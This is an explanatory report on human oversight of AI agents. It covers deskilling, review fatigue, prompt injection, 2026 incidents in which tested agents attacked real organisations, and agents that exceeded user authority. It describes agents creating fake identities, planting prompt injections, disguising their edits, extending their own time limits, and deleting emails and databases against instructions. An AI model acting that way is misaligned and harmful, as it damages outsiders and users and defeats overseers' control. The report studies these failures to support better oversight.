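Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh found that builders of agents tend to concentrate on it. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. An overseer who has a pause button but lacks the knowledge to use it risks becoming a "moral crumple zone," a term Passi and Singh borrow for a person who takes the blame for failures that others shaped.

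People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work, and each has a drawback. An audit afterwards may find the error too late. Monitoring during the work means reading the same dense record while it is still changing. Instructions given in advance can prevent known mistakes, but they take time to write, and a manager who spells out every step saves little time by delegating. The laboratory's researchers argued about how detailed the instructions should be. With a short prompt, the agent had to invent much of the method, while a long one could supply so much of it that the agent's success showed little about its own ability.

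Asking the agent to explain itself does not reliably solve this problem, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong. The fieldwork covers only a few cases from one laboratory, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But it shows that experts looking for faults could be satisfied with a result until they examined how the agent had produced it.

Bainbridge pointed out that plants install automatic control because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept, and better records would not solve this problem. Bainbridge proposed that where a person has to check the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An office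 that applied this to AI agents would have to give up some of the speed it bought them for.

### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge also argued that automation removes the practice that an overseer's judgement depends on. An expert operator who spends years watching a machine may lose the skill to run it. When he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. Lectures cannot replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The office faces this problem when its experienced buyer retires and her replacement has only approved an agent's orders.

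Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. The clearest evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel that doctors use partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. After the introduction, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it arrived.

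The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues describe the fall as 6%, but it was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

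The study was observational, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes in the patients or the season could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

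A later Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
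|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. Six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Its measure also leaves out the smallest growths.

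Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for someone overseeing an agent. An overseer has to take over work that the agent normally does, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

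### Stopping and undoing

An overseer who knows that something is wrong still has to act in time. In the plants Bainbridge described, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. The office's twenty agents would take about 190 to 375 more actions while a manager spent that long getting a feel for their work.

Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically if this is simple and cheap. The office can do this with a purchasing agent, because an afternoon without new stationery does little harm. Stopping an agent halfway through the payroll would be harder, because half the staff would go unpaid. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should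 not be built.

Automatic limits do not always hold. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A system that copes well with small problems can hide when someone should stop it. Bainbridge noted that automatic control compensates for a fault until it is too large to control, and she recommended that such systems fail obviously. An AI purchasing agent might make up for one supplier's late deliveries by ordering from others. The manager would see full shelves and learn of the problem only when the other suppliers ran out too.

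Undoing an agent's actions is the last of the four parts of oversight. In Anthropic's sample of actions by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the office's agents would take 48 irreversible actions a day. If the office could identify them in advance, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each before it took effect. This would be a much better use of the reviewer's time than glancing at 480 actions chosen at random.

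The remaining 99.2% are reversible only in principle, because someone has to notice the error, find everything that depended on it and know what the correct result would have been. If every label in a fly experiment is off by one frame, correcting the labels is easy, but the laboratory also has to redo each analysis that used them. Passi and Singh describe a similar difficulty when an agent completes 80% of a task. The user has to work out whether the remaining 20% needs only tidying up or whether the finished part is based on a wrong assumption.

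### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines many of these problems into a single argument that overseeing agents degrades the abilities oversight requires. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two works are not fully independent.

Their argument begins with the need to supervise an agent while it runs, because testers cannot list in advance everything a flexible system might do. Users do most of this supervision, but they also want the agent to finish their task. An agent produces more material than they can read, so they take shortcuts. Programmers, for instance, trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Each shortcut gives them less practice at weighing evidence, which makes the next review harder. As agents improve, the cases that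 still need a person become rarer and more difficult, and people are less prepared for them.

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this effect. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a proper review takes more effort with every review a boss skips, so checking less makes it reasonable to check even less later.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could change the agents, though they do not measure this effect. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many of their actions users approve. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour outputs that discourage scrutiny, even though nobody intended this. An agent that could predict what its overseer would not inspect might also confine its failures to those areas.

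Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a document to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. They also argue that agents change too fast for people to adjust. Anthropic's usage data suggest at least some adaptation, since experienced programmers approved fewer actions one by one than newcomers did, but interrupted the agent more often.

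Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can encourage unwarranted trust and cannot prevent fatigue after hours of reviewing. They answer the objection that well-aligned agents will not need oversight by arguing that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences depends on the same judgement that they expect to deteriorate.

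Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is indirect. It includes self-reports by programmers, research on older kinds of automation and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would measure whether people who oversee agents for many months come to catch fewer planted errors. They call for more research on how these effects differ between uses of agents. For now, the evidence that reviewers miss errors is much stronger than the evidence that reviewing makes them worse at catching errors.

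### When adding a person makes a decision worse

Many policies respond to these risks by requiring a human in the loop. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) proves that such a rule can make some decisions worse, even if the person knows something the algorithm does not.

Xu gives the example of a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to estimate the risk in each report of maltreatment. A social worker may have useful information of his own, but investigations are a burden to him, so he opens too few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a child in danger does 7 units of harm and a needless investigation does 3. The agency then wants to investigate whenever the risk exceeds 30%, but the social worker does so only above 60%.

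The algorithm puts the risk in one case at 50%. If the agency acts on this estimate, it investigates, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it hands the decision to the social worker, the result depends on how much his own information tells him. His information will move the estimate up or down with equal probability:

| His revised estimate | What he does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | Investigates at 80% | 1.0 |
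| 35% or 65% | Investigates at 65% | 1.75 |
| 45% or 55% | Never investigates | 3.5 |

In the first row, he chooses what the agency would choose if it knew what he knows, so involving him helps. In the second, his information is still useful, but he drops the case at 35%, where the agency would have investigated. In the third, his information never changes what he does, and only his reluctance affects the outcome.

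Xu shows that a person improves the decision only if the two revised estimates fall on opposite sides of the range of disagreement, as 20% and 80% do here. If the person's preferences differ from the organisation's and the person's information is imperfect, then at some estimate the organisation would do better to act on the algorithm alone. A manager who approves orders because refusing them is a nuisance has different preferences from the organisation.

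The proof covers only some decisions. It assumes that the organisation knows how the person is biased and designs the algorithm, and that the algorithm has no goals of its own. An agent that pursues something other than what its deployer wants falls outside the model, so a human check on it may be worth having despite the reviewer's bias. The result is therefore a reason to choose carefully which decisions people review, as the office would by reserving its reviewer for irreversible actions.

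### Helping people review

Several of these weaknesses have plausible remedies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor them. Software can group related actions, which would let a manager see that ten small orders add up to a new supplier contract. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. They can also assign reviews to someone who does not benefit when an action goes through. Bainbridge had already proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

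Bengio and colleagues also list reliance drills, which test whether employees depend too much on AI, and greater personal accountability for decisions. Making people think slowly can counteract the habit of accepting the first suggestion. But some of the evidence for such measures comes from older automation, and how well they work depends on the task and the people. Users may also resist them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, and people often delegate work because they don't want to do it.

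Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are especially useful because they measure how well oversight works, which a clean record cannot do. If the office plants two errors a day among a manager's approvals, she will find about 16 of the 20 in two working weeks if she catches 80%, but only about three if she catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. The office would have to make sure the false orders never go out. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling staff that some errors are tests might reduce this problem. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and the office could use the results to punish tired reviewers instead of giving them a rest.

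AI can help when agents take more actions than people can review. Software can check every action against fixed rules, compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, or warn a reviewer who has begun to approve everything. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers let through, so an automated reviewer can be far better than a tired person. Such tools could greatly weaken the argument that oversight must fall behind as agents spread.

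They also make human reviewers dependent on them. A reviewer who sees only the 120 flagged actions gradually forgets what the other 5,880 normally look like, and so has less basis for judging whether the filter still works. An agent and a filter built on the same model may miss the same problems. The monitors also have to keep pace with the agents, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An office that relies on an automated reviewer therefore needs to retest it whenever the agents change, and to keep having a person check some unflagged actions. That check is easy to cut because it takes most of an hour a day and usually finds nothing.

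## Internet access as the default

The sixty-person office can check its purchasing agent's work because most of that work happens on the office's own systems. Suppose the office now gives the agent a web browser to compare prices anywhere. The browser also lets the agent submit forms, open accounts and send messages, although the manager sees it as a bigger catalogue. The agent can now affect and be affected by strangers, including people who have never heard of the office.

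### What a connection adds

A browser exposes the agent to text from anyone who can publish a web page. A language model receives its user's instructions and the pages it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that text, which might make a purchasing agent rank one supplier first or disclose rival suppliers' prices. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated such attacks on products built on language models, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, warns against combining private data, material from strangers and a way to send information out. The office's agent already had private data, and the browser adds the other two.

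Rare attacks add up when agents read a lot. If the office's twenty agents each read 200 pages a day, they read 4,000 in total. Suppose one page in 100,000 contains hidden instructions and one attempt in ten works. The office then suffers a successful attack about once every 250 working days, or once a year. The true rate could be much higher, because attackers can target pages that purchasing agents are likely to visit and test their attacks on the same commercial models that the office uses.

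A connection also lets the agent's actions reach people who never agreed to deal with it. If the agent swamps a small website with enquiries, the website's owner, unlike the office's suppliers, has no contract and no phone number to call. The owner bears nearly all of the loss, so the office's share, s in the earlier model of reviews, is close to zero, and the office has little financial reason to check. Allowing the agent only to read would prevent many such harms, but not all. The agent has to send a request to read anything on the web, and its search terms alone can reveal what the office plans to buy.

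Some of what the agent does online also remains after the task ends. If each of the twenty agents registers with one new website a week, the office has about 1,000 new accounts after a year, some with a saved payment card. These accounts stay open even if the agents are deleted, and anyone who finds the passwords can use them.

Finally, an agent with internet access can have effects that its deployer cannot reverse alone. When an agent publishes a file, other people's software may download and run it within minutes, and the deployer has no list of who received it. The deployer can still switch the agent off in seconds, but undoing what it has done depends on website owners, hosting companies and strangers, who first have to learn that something is wrong.

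### From the box to the browser

Early writers on advanced AI often assumed that its makers would keep it isolated, and argued about whether isolation would work. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI and tried, in text chats, to persuade volunteers to release him. The first two did, but he never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, analysed an AI that could act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous, partly because people would act on its answers.

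Companies connected their models to the internet because this made them more useful. In December 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT could search the web and follow links to answer questions. Its developers noted that even following a link can have side effects. They judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit these dangerously, but warned that the risk would grow with capability. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let ChatGPT browse, run code and use other companies' services, for example to order groceries. It limited its own browsing tool to retrieving pages and gave the code tool no internet access. By July 2025, it was selling an agent with a full browser and a terminal for running typed commands.

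Isolation limits the damage an agent can do, even if the model's aims are wrong or its overseers misunderstand them. But it also rules out much useful work, since an agent that cannot reach suppliers cannot buy anything. Isolation is seldom complete, because even an agent that only writes software usually needs to download some. People who test AI for dangerous abilities have another reason to connect it, since a human attacker would also have internet access. Connecting AI for this reason led to one of the incidents of 2026.

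### The institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models could do in the hands of an attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools. It also switched off the classifiers that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, and in ten of these an agent took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

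| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source software project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the volunteers who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some containing malicious code, and planted prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, where it expected other AI systems to read them.

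Accounts that an agent creates can outlast its task. In another of the behaviours, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the instructions.

AISI found no real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The people who were vigilant were outsiders who did not know they were the last safeguard in a government test.

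On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The cleanup took longer and required help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI also had to contact the people the agents had approached.

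AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. The WebGPT paper had warned of the same problem in 2021.

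### Models that were online without their testers knowing

AISI knew that its agents were online, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which neither the company nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. In these capture-the-flag exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products.

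Anthropic needed several searches to find the incidents. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic discovered connected runs that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

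| Model | What it reached | How its actions ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of third parties | It attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and user data of a real company that shared the fictional target's name; it also deleted records | It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository, 15 outside systems and a security company's live database | The session timed out while it was preparing another attack |
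| Internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that inspect new packages in isolation. One of them nevertheless leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the company's database, an intrusion that removing the package could not reverse.

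By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion. No one watching the tests had stepped in either, although each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### A revised diagnosis

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation, and they kept repeating this in their written reasoning. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributed their behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task).

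The evidence comes mainly from experiments on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of information from the run by itself. They judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, though the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but with the added signs it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

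In another experiment, Anthropic replayed a run from the middle, after it had already gone wrong, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before a harmful step, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Starting at that point may exaggerate how fast an instruction loses its effect. Still, an overseer's instruction at the start of a 34-hour run looks like weak protection.

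The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. When it later realised its mistake, it immediately ended the attack without prompting. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, since the model was its most recent. But the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays of the run, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that the company was off limits.

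### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI had meant to keep offline and mostly apart from one another. They reached the internet, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and limited private data. One OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI later deleted the message board unknowingly while repairing a system that the agents had overloaded, and the agents built another. Its security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion.

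Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

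Meta disclosed that a testing error had put one of its models online and that the model had then broken into another company, according to Scientific American. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, with the Indian Express putting the number of companies at three.

The incidents have different causes. AISI connected its agents on purpose, Anthropic and Meta did so by accident, and OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Several of the cases also share a supplier, Irregular, which built all four of the exercises in which Claude got out. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the public internet through a misconfigured test at Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic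 scanned 481 million transcripts* therefore places the problem in the supply chain for tests rather than in each model, though this doesn't explain what the models did once they were online.

### How much the tests say about ordinary agents

These incidents are a poor guide to products on sale because the safeguards were missing. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and that the classifier behind auto mode would have blocked two. In a later test, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

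The tasks were also unusual because each one instructed the model to break into something, which a request to buy office chairs does not suggest. Office work can more easily share the pressure of a task that cannot be done, such as buying a chair that nobody makes any more. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These tests cannot show whether agents overreach in everyday work.

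AISI's runs were too few to give reliable rates. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. The five models that never overstepped had 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. These ranges also assume that the runs were independent, which they were not, because some agents used accounts that others had left. Anthropic's search found seven bad runs among 481 million records, but that total is a poor basis for a rate because most of the records came from agents that had neither an internet connection nor a reason to misuse one.

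It is also unclear what the models took to be real, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed the same pattern, though less prominently. A mistaken belief that the situation was simulated therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour.

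Newer models do not reliably behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both results come from simulations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use.

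The incidents are therefore strong evidence that connected agents can do such things, but only weak evidence of how often they will. AISI says it cannot yet estimate the likelihood in other settings. It adds that the danger extends beyond the public's use of AI, because developers and trusted partners run capable agents internally with fewer safeguards.

### Making the connection an exception

AISI decided that this was enough to reverse its default. It had already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. Now its staff must justify internet access before they grant it, and monitors watch each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until these changes were in place, and resumed most of its testing at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).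 However, restricting the connection makes a test less like a real attack, so the test may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. AISI is trying to design controls that keep as much realism as possible.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a similar rule for the company's own cyber tests and for partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers should keep the agent offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the partner to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. The partner should also check that the task can be solved, and tell the agent not to use the internet rather than claim that it has no access. In the July incidents, the models were falsely told they had no access, which gave them a reason to treat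 everything they found online as part of the exercise.

OpenAI has put more barriers between its riskier research systems and the internet, so that breaking through one barrier should no longer be enough to get out. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

These rules cover laboratories and their testing partners. Anthropic states that its testing practices do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards, and these customers often buy an agent because it has internet access. When the office subscribes to an agent with a browser, nobody there has to justify the internet access, and the manager may never have considered it as a separate decision.

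## When agents act beyond the authority they were given

The agents in the cybersecurity tests of 2026 were told to break into something. Most agents at work have a harmless task and a well-meaning user, but they can still do things the user never agreed to.

Suppose the manager of the sixty-person office asks its purchasing agent to tidy up the supplier list, meaning that it should merge duplicate entries. The agent's login also lets it delete suppliers, cancel their contracts and write to them, and her request doesn't rule that out. The agent may assume that nobody uses the firm with no orders since spring, but someone who had worked at the office for a year would know that it is the only supplier that still repairs the old copier.

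People leave such things out of instructions because colleagues don't need to hear them. With conventional software, an administrator defines in advance which accounts may do what, but an agent receives much of its authority in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context. Its login often allows much more than those sentences do, because the office created it for an employee it trusted to stick to her job. An agent can also find access that nobody meant it to use, such as a password in an old spreadsheet.

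The manager could add a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. This works only if the model takes the rule into account when it acts, and by then it may have read thousands of lines of other text. The manager could also give the agent a login without permission to delete suppliers, which would block those deletions whatever the model does.

### An inbox and a database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. It had handled a low-stakes test inbox well for weeks (TechBriefly, 2026), so she connected it to her larger, real one. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

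The agent started deleting emails. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes this to compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long session to fit the amount of text a model can process at once. The shortened version omitted the instruction to wait. A screenshot that Willison reposted shows the agent preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list.

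Yue messaged the agent from her phone while it was deleting her emails, but it carried on until she ran to her Mac mini and killed every process on it. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of them.

When she complained, the agent replied "I violated it. You're right to be upset", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The reply is weak evidence about what caused the violation, because a language model can write such an apology from the complaint alone. The earlier weeks of good behaviour were also weak evidence of the agent's reliability if the test inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction.

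In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found the key it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains, but the key worked for any operation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so one command deleted both.

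The deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to step in. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The latest separate backup was three months old, and Crane helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

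OpenClaw broke an explicit rule while using access that Yue had deliberately given it, whereas the PocketOS agent used a key that nobody had meant it to have. Neither agent had to get past a technical barrier, and no attacker was involved.

### One test run in five

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep under controlled conditions. They define each task by an authorisation contract, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and specific actions outside what the user assigned. A run is out of authorisation if the agent takes any of those actions, even if no damage follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it exceeds its authority by posting sensitive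 code in a reply from the user's account.

The researchers expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task contains a pressure that might lead the agent to exceed its authority. Some pressures come from the instruction, such as a phrase with two plausible readings. Others come from the surroundings, such as an urgent item next to the assigned one, or so much material that the agent loses an early detail, as apparently happened to Yue's agent. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure is a malicious instruction or a forged approval. The researchers left the forbidden actions possible but made sure that the agent could finish without them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered a warning.

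Four models attempted every task in three software frameworks, at low and at high reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Of the 6,864 runs, 1,315 went beyond the user's authority, or 19.2%. Among the 24 combinations of model, framework and effort, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Averaged over the frameworks, the rates were as follows:

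| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep its authority less often and Claude Sonnet 5 more often, so the overall rate barely changed. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped about as often when this caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. They gave in to ordinary pressures more often (23.5%) than to malicious instructions (17.6%), perhaps because developers train models to resist attacks.

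Asking the user looks more promising as a remedy. Agents that asked a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But Zhang and colleagues did not control which agents asked, so the same caution may explain both the questions and the restraint. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question, the agent asked only after it had overstepped. The simulated user also reliably refused forbidden proposals, which a manager handling dozens of requests a day might not do.

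According to the paper, someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This overstates the risk in ordinary work, because the researchers built every task around a known temptation. In other respects the figure may be too low, because the researchers counted only forbidden actions they had listed in advance and gave the agents just five minutes per task, which excludes anything that develops over days.

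A smaller experiment in the same study repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each agent (a combination of model, framework and effort). If every run had an independent 19% chance of an overstep, about 47% of the pairings of agent and task would have produced at least one in three attempts, but only 24% did. The same agents therefore tend to fail at the same tasks, so an office that tests an agent on its own routine work should find many of those failures before they cause harm.

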